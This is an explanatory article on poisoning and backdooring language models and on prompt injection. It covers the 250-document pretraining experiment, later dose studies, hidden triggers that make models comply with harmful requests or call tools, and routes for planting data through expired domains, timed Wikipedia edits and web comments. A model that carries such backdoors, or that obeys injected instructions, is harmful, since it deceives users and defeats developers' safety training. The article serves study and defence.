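# Attacks on language models through poisoned training data, hijacked instruction tuning and conflicting multimodal prompts

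## How language models are trained and prompted, and where outsiders can reach them

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, most of it by strangers. In use, it also processes strangers' writing in messages, documents, web pages and photographs. Outsiders can attack the model through either its training data or this later input, without breaking into anyone's computer. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a trained model's input so that it follows them instead of the user's.

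Poisoning is older than prompt injection. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding the first Trojan in a neural network in 2013. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added stickers to stop signs in an image classifier's training photographs, which taught it to misread signs with stickers. Prompt injection arrived with chat models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dates the term to 2022.

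### Whose data goes in

In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles claims for a home insurer. Policyholders write to it and send photographs of burst pipes, and it looks up repair prices on the web and drafts a decision. A large developer made the underlying model and the insurer adapted it. Several organisations often share the work of collecting data, training the model and building the application in this way, according to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

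The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge corpus of mostly web pages. Developers now publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and data that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same size ranges and adds datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace, two sites where anyone with an account can post.

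A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 50,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, so software filters the training data. OpenAI reports using quality filters, removing duplicates and running classifiers to detect illegal material. These filters are not designed to catch planted text, which can be legal, well written and unique.

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. This begins with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), in which the model trains further on pairs of instructions and good responses. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining corpus and more carefully made, but many outsiders still contribute to them. OpenAI lists vendors, experienced professionals and synthetic examples among its sources, and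 third parties' models generated some of those examples. The insurer would probably do its own round of tuning on old correspondence, half of which came from claimants.

Preference training comes next, and uses judgements of which of two responses is better. The developer can train the assistant directly on those judgements, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Alternatively, it can train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards responses that score well (RLHF). NIST points out that developers may deliberately gather the data for instruction tuning and RLHF from a large number of people. Anthropic's summary of its training text lists preference data, as well as chats and coding sessions from users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow the use, though it does not tie those chats to any one stage.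 Someone with an ordinary account may therefore be able to contribute training text.

Once the assistant is in use, the software assembles a new prompt for each claim. The prompt starts with the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the customer's letter and photograph, then any web pages or stored documents the software has fetched. This fetching is called retrieval-augmented generation. At this stage, the customer supplies data, and so does any plumber whose price list the assistant looks up.

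### What the training sum rewards

Pretraining and instruction tuning share one objective. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the text that should follow it, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $p(y \mid x,\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after reading $x$. For a long $y$ the model adds up the cost token by token. In pretraining, $x$ is simply the text so far and $y$ the next token. The cost of a pair is close to zero when the model thought the right continuation nearly certain (0.01 at a probability of 0.99) and large when it thought it unlikely (4.6 at a probability of 0.01).

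The sum contains no information about who wrote a pair or why. An attacker who adds pairs to $D$ therefore adds terms to the sum. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) formulates a poisoning attack as the same minimisation over the union of the clean pairs and the attacker's pairs.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) offers a harmless example. Its small model answers questions about capital cities, and users often suggest an answer. Here $T$ stands for some short, odd phrase:

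- Clean pair: "What is the capital of Peru? I think it's Quito." → "The answer is Lima."
- Poisoned pair: "$T$ What is the capital of Peru? I think it's Quito." → "The answer is Quito."

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the dataset holds 1,000 clean pairs and 50 poisoned ones, and that the model gives probability 0.99 to whichever answer its current rule favours and 0.01 to the other. Three rules it might settle on cost this much:

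| Rule | Cost on clean pairs | Cost on poisoned pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the right capital | 10 | 230 | 240 |
| Always agree with the user | 4,605 | 0.5 | about 4,606 |
| Agree with the user only after $T$ | 10 | 0.5 | about 11 |

Training strongly favors the conditional rule, which also leaves the clean answers unchanged because the 1,000 clean pairs penalize any drift in them. The rarity of $T$ helps the attacker too. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) explains that a phrase that almost never occurs in natural text gives training an easy shortcut from the phrase to the attacker's output, whatever else the input contains. In that paper's set-up, training on 400 poisoned and 400 clean harmful requests teaches a model to refuse by default and comply when the phrase appears.

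Adding clean examples to poisoned data can make the poison more effective, at least when the two look alike. Without the clean rows in the table, "always agree" and "agree only after $T$" have the same total loss, 0.5, on the 50 poisoned pairs, so the loss doesn't push the model to pick out the phrase. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real training. Small sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor by themselves planted a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

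Real training takes many small steps and may not arrive at the simplest rule, so the result is somewhat less tidy than the table suggests. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an attack triggered by the length of the input, with no special word. With 90 poisoned samples, the attack worked on an average of 91% of the inputs that met the length condition. On Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 91.68% to 91.01%, a drop that few owners would notice.

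### Backdoors and how researchers score them

The planted rule in these examples is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string, a topic, a pattern in an image or, as in *MetaBackdoor*, a length. The payload is the output or action the attacker wants from the backdoor. In the capital-city example the payload is agreement with the user's wrong guess, and in a model that controls tools it could be a command. Testers seldom find a backdoor by luck, since they would have to guess the trigger.

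The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write it as an average:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(y_i, M(x_i))$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are test inputs that contain the trigger, $M(x_i)$ is the poisoned model's output, $y_i$ is the reference answer and $F$ is a success function that the attacker chooses. For a targeted attack, $F$ is 1 only if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, while for an untargeted attack, $F$ is 1 for any wrong answer.

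Suppose the capital-city model gets 100 triggered questions, repeats the user's suggestion on 70, gives some other wrong capital on 20 and is right on 10. Its ASR is 70% by the targeted rule and 90% by the untargeted one. The untargeted figure also overstates the attack's effect, because a small model gets some capitals wrong even without poisoning. The clean accuracy in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is about 0.88, so an untargeted count there would start at around 12%. For open-ended text, $F$ can take values between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score, and the "rate" is then an average strength. ASRs from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

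ASR should be read alongside clean performance, which is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, because an attack that badly damages clean performance is likely to be noticed. Fendley and colleagues also define the poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data. One test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) used 20 poisoned samples among 440, a rate of 4.5%. For pretraining, the poison rate may be the wrong measure, since a near-constant number of planted documents (about 250 in the best-known experiment) was enough across model sizes, a result that *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) credits to Souly and colleagues.

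### How a photograph joins the sentence

The insurer's customers send pictures, so the assistant needs a multimodal model, one that takes images or sound as well as text. A language model turns each text token into a list of numbers, or vector, and computes on the resulting sequence. To add a picture, engineers have to turn it into vectors of the same kind.

Google's Gemma 3 models show how an image becomes part of a prompt, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The software cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. A vision encoder, a separate network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors. A learned projection then converts each vector to the width that the language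 model uses, and the resulting 256 "visual tokens" go into the prompt alongside the text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, also describes models that keep the image vectors separate and let the text layers draw on them through cross-attention.

A common way to train the projection, described in *LatentLens* (2026), is to show the system captioned pictures and minimise the sum of $-\log p$ over the caption tokens, where $p$ is the probability of each token given the picture and the caption so far. Training thus favours image vectors that help predict words. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a shared space that is often anchored to text. Developers also want models to read signs, forms and screenshots, and OpenAI includes images containing text in GPT-6 Astra's training data. So when a claimant's photograph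 contains a handwritten note, the content of the note enters the same sequence as the insurer's instructions.

### Orders and content in one stream

Developers try to make the model treat the insurer's instructions as orders and the note as only something in a picture. They put special markers in the sequence to show where the system prompt, the user's turn or a fetched page begins, and they train models to give some of these parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens in the same stream, and the model takes account of them only because it was trained to. With a database, programmers can avoid this problem by passing a customer's name through a channel that the engine will never run as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such channel, because it only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a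 line in a CV telling the model to approve the application.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak the markers are. They wrapped identical web text in the markers for different speakers and trained simple classifiers to recognise each speaker's marker from the model's internal activity. Then they ran a short conversation through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Although every line was marked as the user's, the classifiers rated passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning and 2% user. In a larger test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion about who was speaking was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

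Those experiments used only text, and images probably make the problem worse. A photograph that a customer attaches normally sits inside the customer's turn, so even a model that respected every marker would give any text in the photograph the customer's authority, no matter who wrote it.

### Changing the model or changing what it reads

Poisoning changes a model's parameters and prompt injection does not, though the planted text can be much the same in both. Suppose a plumber's price list contains planted text. If the developer's crawler collected the page before pretraining and the text shifted the parameters, that is poisoning. Every company that builds on the model inherits the change, and deleting the page afterwards does not reverse it. If the assistant instead fetches the page while working on a claim and obeys the text, that is prompt injection. The damage is limited to the claims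 for which the assistant read the page, and taking the page down ends the attack.

Backdoors blur this distinction slightly, because they need both poisoned data in training and a trigger in use. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) separates cases where an ally of the poisoner types the trigger from cases where an honest user sets it off by accident. In the insurer example, the ally would be a dishonest claimant who knows the phrase, and the honest user would be any customer who happens to use it.

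Attacks called "poisoning" do not always change a model's parameters. NIST correctly lists "knowledge base poisoning", planting a document in the store that a retrieval system searches, under indirect prompt injection (injection through a third party's content), because no training takes place. In "model poisoning", the attacker tampers with the training procedure or supplies a doctored model. Fendley and colleagues distinguish this from data poisoning, where the victim does the training and the attacker supplies only data.

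"Instruction-tuning hijack" is also a loose name. Researchers call this instruction data poisoning, or poisoning of instruction tuning, and tend to reserve "hijack" for a different attack, in which an agent obeys injected commands. "Prompt collision", for a conflict between inputs that reach a model through different channels, is looser still. The usual terms are multimodal, cross-modal or visual prompt injection when an image carries instructions, and adversarial attack when someone has altered its pixels to mislead the model. Li and colleagues have a heading for "modality conflicts", but it includes clashes between image and text that no attacker arranged.

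## The 250-document experiment and how much poison a model needs

Researchers used to measure the dose of a pretraining attack as a share of the corpus. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training text. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb called Chinchilla-optimal training. At that ratio, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on about 260 billion tokens, and the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them. If an attack's success depends on this share, attackers need more poisoned text as models grow, and the largest models are the safest.

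Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for the backdoors they tried. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, published the study in October 2025, when it was the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on.

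### Seventy-two models and a measure of gibberish

The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus. To separate the effects of corpus size and model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to 24 combinations. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

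The payload was a denial-of-service attack, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then random tokens. Anthropic says it chose this payload because the effect is easy to measure and researchers can check it right after pretraining, whereas a payload such as insecure code shows up reliably only after further training for that task. An attacker could conceivably use such a backdoor by putting the trigger on a website to make models produce gibberish whenever they retrieve its pages.

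To score gibberish, the team used perplexity, which for a generated text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token given everything before it. This is the same $-\log p$ that training minimises, averaged over the text and then turned back from a logarithm. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely options. Coherent prose scores low because each word narrows down the next, and random tokens score high. The team took 300 clean excerpts, let each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the two averages. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by that point the text had visibly fallen apart.

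The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, where perplexity ended training more than 200 above normal. The increase was roughly 400 to 500 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The smallest model was the hardest to poison, as its perplexity started climbing only about three quarters of the way through training and finished around 240 above normal. With 500 documents, the four models' curves nearly overlap and end at increases of about 355 to 460.

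The backdoor appeared quite suddenly. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, triggered text stayed normal until the model had processed about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then its perplexity rose sharply. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents therefore probably stopped just short of a threshold, and there is nothing special about 250, which was the next dose the team tried. Extra poison beyond the threshold did little, and the largest models' triggered output was no more garbled with 500 documents than with 250.

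### From documents to percentages

Poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with each training corpus, sized at 20 tokens per parameter, and shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the corpus.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
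|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The poisoned share falls about 22-fold from the top row to the bottom. If an attack's success depended on that share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. An attacker can write 250 documents in an afternoon with a text generator, so the difference matters when estimating the threat. A larger corpus also includes more pages that outsiders control, and Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as training sets grow.

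Souly and colleagues suggest that dilution doesn't help because two effects offset each other. Larger models see more clean text, but they also learn from fewer examples. Another possible reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding billions of them adds hardly any terms to the training sum that contradict the planted rule. This argument isn't conclusive, because a model processes its corpus in order, and the association could fade during the extra training steps on clean text between poisoned documents.

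### Tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model

Pretraining a new model for every variation would have been expensive, so the team ran its follow-up tests on Pythia-6.9B, an open model released with its intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training from the checkpoint halfway through the original pretraining, with poison mixed into the data. They also changed the payload from gibberish to a switch from English to German after the trigger. A language switch is closer to what a serious attacker would want, because the text stays coherent and changes in a specific way.

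Here the score was the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model changed language. The team also recorded clean accuracy (how often the model stayed in English without the trigger) and near-trigger accuracy (how often it stayed in English after a phrase that resembled the trigger). A low near-trigger accuracy means that similar phrases also set off the backdoor, so someone might find it by accident.

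The team varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). In one set of runs, the overall poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR still followed the number of poisoned examples the model had processed so far, and runs with very different poison rates fell on nearly the same curve.

Density did have some effect. When a larger share of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. A gradient step is a single adjustment of the parameters, computed from one batch, which here held 1,024 examples. At 50% density, 512 poisoned examples fit into one batch and influence a single step, while at 10% density they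 spread over five. Similar examples in one batch push the parameters in much the same direction, so each additional one adds less. The team left the hypothesis for future work and expects the effect to matter little in a real attack, where poisoned pages would be far apart in the corpus.

Another test varied how much clean text a model was trained on before the poison. The team took checkpoints from batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-batch pretraining run and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples. This fits the claim that clean data doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't further confirm the 250-document figure, because the models received about 16 times as many poisoned examples, all at once.

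Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. Once the attack success rate (ASR) had reached nearly 100%, the team trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they did not propose a pattern. In another run, which received five poisoned batches just before the end of pretraining, the ASR fell roughly logarithmically, fast at first and then more slowly. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly over the same period. Poison that comes early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but more precise and harder to find.

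However, 1,700 steps is only about 1% of Pythia's full pretraining run, so these curves do not show what would remain after ten or fifty times as much clean text. The 72 models trained from scratch do not show this either, because their poison was scattered through the whole corpus and they kept encountering new poisoned documents until training ended.

### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the number of poisoned examples also determines an attack's success in instruction tuning. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and tried to plant a backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests. The training set combined ordinary instructions with good answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. The last two types always appeared in equal numbers. The researchers trained on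 between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, repeated each setting five times and reported the median. For a given number of poisoned examples, the hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the ASR.

They also fitted a formula to these results by symbolic regression, an automated search for simple equations that match data. With $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $n$, it gives

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

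Solving for $\beta$ shows that the poison needed to reach a fixed ASR grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. When $n$ goes from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs between three and four more examples, whatever the target ASR. The equation is only approximate, since it can never give an ASR above 86%, and one of the team's poisoned Llama models complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The authors warn that many other functions would fit. For Pythia's pretraining, the best fit did not include the size of the dataset.

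The team ran a similar test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German with an ASR above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had on Llama. The team couldn't say why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

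So the number of poisoned examples needed barely depends on the amount of clean data, but it does depend on other factors. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters. On GPT-3.5-turbo, reaching an 80% ASR took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. Another is the order of the data. Poison worked best when the team scattered it through the dataset. When they put it all at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the ASR down to almost zero. The developer controls both the learning rate and the order, and an outsider who plants examples can't know either.

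### What the experiment did not test

TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* told readers that this little corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim, now also common, that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* is more careful and refers only to the models the team tested.

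The claim that 250 documents can poison "any model" goes too far because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. That size was affordable for an experiment with dozens of runs, but it is small by 2026 standards. The largest training corpora now hold more than 10 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times what the 13-billion model trained on. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up about 0.000004% of the text. The number of documents needed showed no sign of changing between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so it is reasonable to worry that the pattern continues in larger models, but Anthropic itself calls this unclear.

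The models were also corrupt only in a limited sense, because they wrote normally until they met the trigger and then produced nonsense, which a user would notice at once. Anthropic notes that earlier work had already found other behaviors, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, harder to plant than gibberish. Post-2025 evidence supports this, as the next tests show.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the backdoors are permanent. Clean pretraining eroded them, and Souly and colleagues also tried a small imitation of safety training. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which trained directly against the payload without using the trigger. On Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the attack success rate to almost zero, and on GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 brought it below 30%. The test favoured the defender, who in practice would not know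 which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and other groups have found mixed results on that question.

Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty was always getting any text into a developer's training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could already make that page as long as they liked.

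### Later tests of the constant

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that 250 documents are enough for any payload. The team tried to make an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, put them through clean post-training and gave each triggered prompt 32 attempts, counting a success if any attempt worked. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0.0% at all three sizes. With 2,500, it was at most 1.7% at the end of post-training, in single runs. The attack failed even under this lenient scoring, so 250 documents are clearly not enough for this payload. The experiment doesn't show whether the small dose never planted the backdoor or post-training removed it, because the base models had not yet learned the chat format in which the team measured success.

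Hu and colleagues also mistakenly list the 2025 experiment among those whose backdoors survive instruction tuning and DPO. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and their backdoors mostly disappeared in a small-scale approximation of such a test.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples appears to decide whether a backdoor takes hold, but the number needed varies with the backdoor. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Those backdoors were meant to trigger a hidden tool call, whereas 50 to 90 examples were enough for a change of language, so 250 is not a general figure.

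The dilution effect that Clarke and colleagues found poses a different kind of problem for the constant-number view, because it suggests that clean data can help the attacker a great deal in fine-tuning. In one of their experiments, 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no replies in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples in the same format, the model replied in German to 72% of triggered prompts. With twenty times as much poison and no clean data, the rate was at most 4%. When they fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at about 59% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero with all of it poisoned.

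This need not contradict the Llama results. Souly and colleagues always included one refusal for every poisoned example, so their training data contrasted prompts with and without the trigger from the start, and the clean data they then added was mostly unrelated instructions. Clarke and colleagues got their strongest effect from clean examples that closely matched the poisoned ones. They also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In an experiment with bird names, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total number of examples the same reduced the planted behaviour from about 77% of replies to 8%.

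A theory has begun to form around these results. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a network with a single neuron, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Their attacker has two quantities to spend: the poisoned fraction of the data, $\pi$, and the strength of the trigger, $\alpha$, meaning how far it moves an input away from normal ones. They ask how strong the trigger must be as the fraction shrinks:

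- If the network's internal features stay fixed during training, $\alpha$ must grow in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$.
- If the network learns its features from the data, as modern ones do, $\alpha$ need only grow in proportion to $\pi^{-1/4}$.

If the attacker has a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be ten times stronger in a network with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times stronger in one that learns its features. Accuracy on clean data hardly changes in either case. The same gap appeared in networks trained on synthetic data and on standard sets of small images.

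The theory only partly fits the language-model results. Across the four model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained, the poisoned fraction fell 22-fold, which under the second rule would require a trigger about 2.2 times stronger. They used the same trigger throughout, and it worked at least as well on the big models. The single-neuron theory therefore helps explain why a small poisoned fraction can be enough, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed didn't rise with model size. The better sample efficiency of larger models may make up the difference, though nobody has measured that directly.

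### Planted medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues' January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* is often quoted alongside the 250-document result, but it concerns a different attack. This attack has no trigger and aims to make a model repeat false medical claims to anyone who asks.

The researchers simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training corpus, according to NYU Langone. They were concerned about false articles hidden in web pages for crawlers to collect. TechSpot reports that they worked on three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery. They generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In the best-known test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This was 0.001% of the corpus, or about 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content in the model's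 output rose by 4.8%.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language tests, and NYU Langone says the same of the usual open medical benchmarks. A hospital that compared models by their scores would have had no reason to reject a poisoned one, which is perhaps the study's most useful finding for a buyer.

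The researchers therefore built a check on the model's output instead. It compares the model's statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as those between drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flagged passages that were harmful, was 85.7%. This implies that roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless.

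Both studies involve tiny percentages, but the medical attack used eight times as many documents and had a far milder effect. This is to be expected, because clean text doesn't counteract a rare trigger, while every accurate page about vaccines counteracts a false claim about them, and a larger corpus contains more of those pages. The poisoned share may well matter, then, for an attack without a trigger. The medical study's headline figure can't settle this, because it comes from one amount of poison in one size of corpus.

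Two 2026 papers on other attacks without triggers do find that the poisoned share of the training data matters. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. The rise followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, so damage to general quality grows smoothly with the fraction. They needed larger fractions than backdoor attacks use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested comments planted in public discussions to make a model favour one named entity over another. In its 65-million-parameter base model, the preference for the planted answer rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%.

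## Getting planted text from web pages into a training corpus

In the experiments on dose, researchers added the poisoned text to the training data themselves, but an outsider has to plant it on the web. A developer's crawler may never visit the page, the software that extracts the page's text may drop the planted part, and a quality filter may discard what remains.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

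*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can plant data in image datasets without relying on luck. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because the pictures would be costly to store and legally awkward to distribute. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads each picture from its original address, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and whoever buys one decides what its addresses return. The team priced lapsed domains and found that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images.

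To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains for each one, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack by swapping 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases.

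The other route Carlini and colleagues studied was Wikipedia, which offers developers periodic copies of its articles because it forbids them to crawl the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment would rarely end up in a copy. But the copying job went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the team could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the site. Without editing any articles, the team estimated from 18 months of edit history that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a copy, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that.

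They found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was serving adverts.

Both routes have fairly easy fixes. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and downloaders can discard anything that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this. However, harmless resizing also changes the hash, so downloaders lose good images too. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that volunteers' corrections could be included. Neither fix carries over to ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original to compare against and often no moderators.

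### Comments on other people's pages

Ordinary web pages matter more than Wikipedia for language models. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, while Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for it. Graf and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked how often a comment posted on someone else's page would reach a finished corpus. To test this without posting on real sites, they replaced the comments on stored Common Crawl pages with planted questions and answers that favoured one company over another, then ran the pages through the software that built Dolma 3.

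Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

The filtering has three stages of its own. For an attacker who tries 100,000 pages picked at random from the crawl, the numbers work out like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
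| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | about 704 |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | about 284 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | about 134 |

So the three filters together let through 5.5% of the extracted pages, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13% of the pages tried.

Most of the losses are unrelated to the poison, because the filters evaluate each page as a whole and keep or remove a planted comment along with the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. When Graf and colleagues had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, the pass rate didn't improve significantly.

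At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Most of those pages would have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. This estimate favors the attacker because it counts every page that has comments, and in a separate count only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker used only those, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. Spam protection that runs on a site's own server, which can't be detected from a stored page, would raise the number further. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider it within reach of automated commenting.

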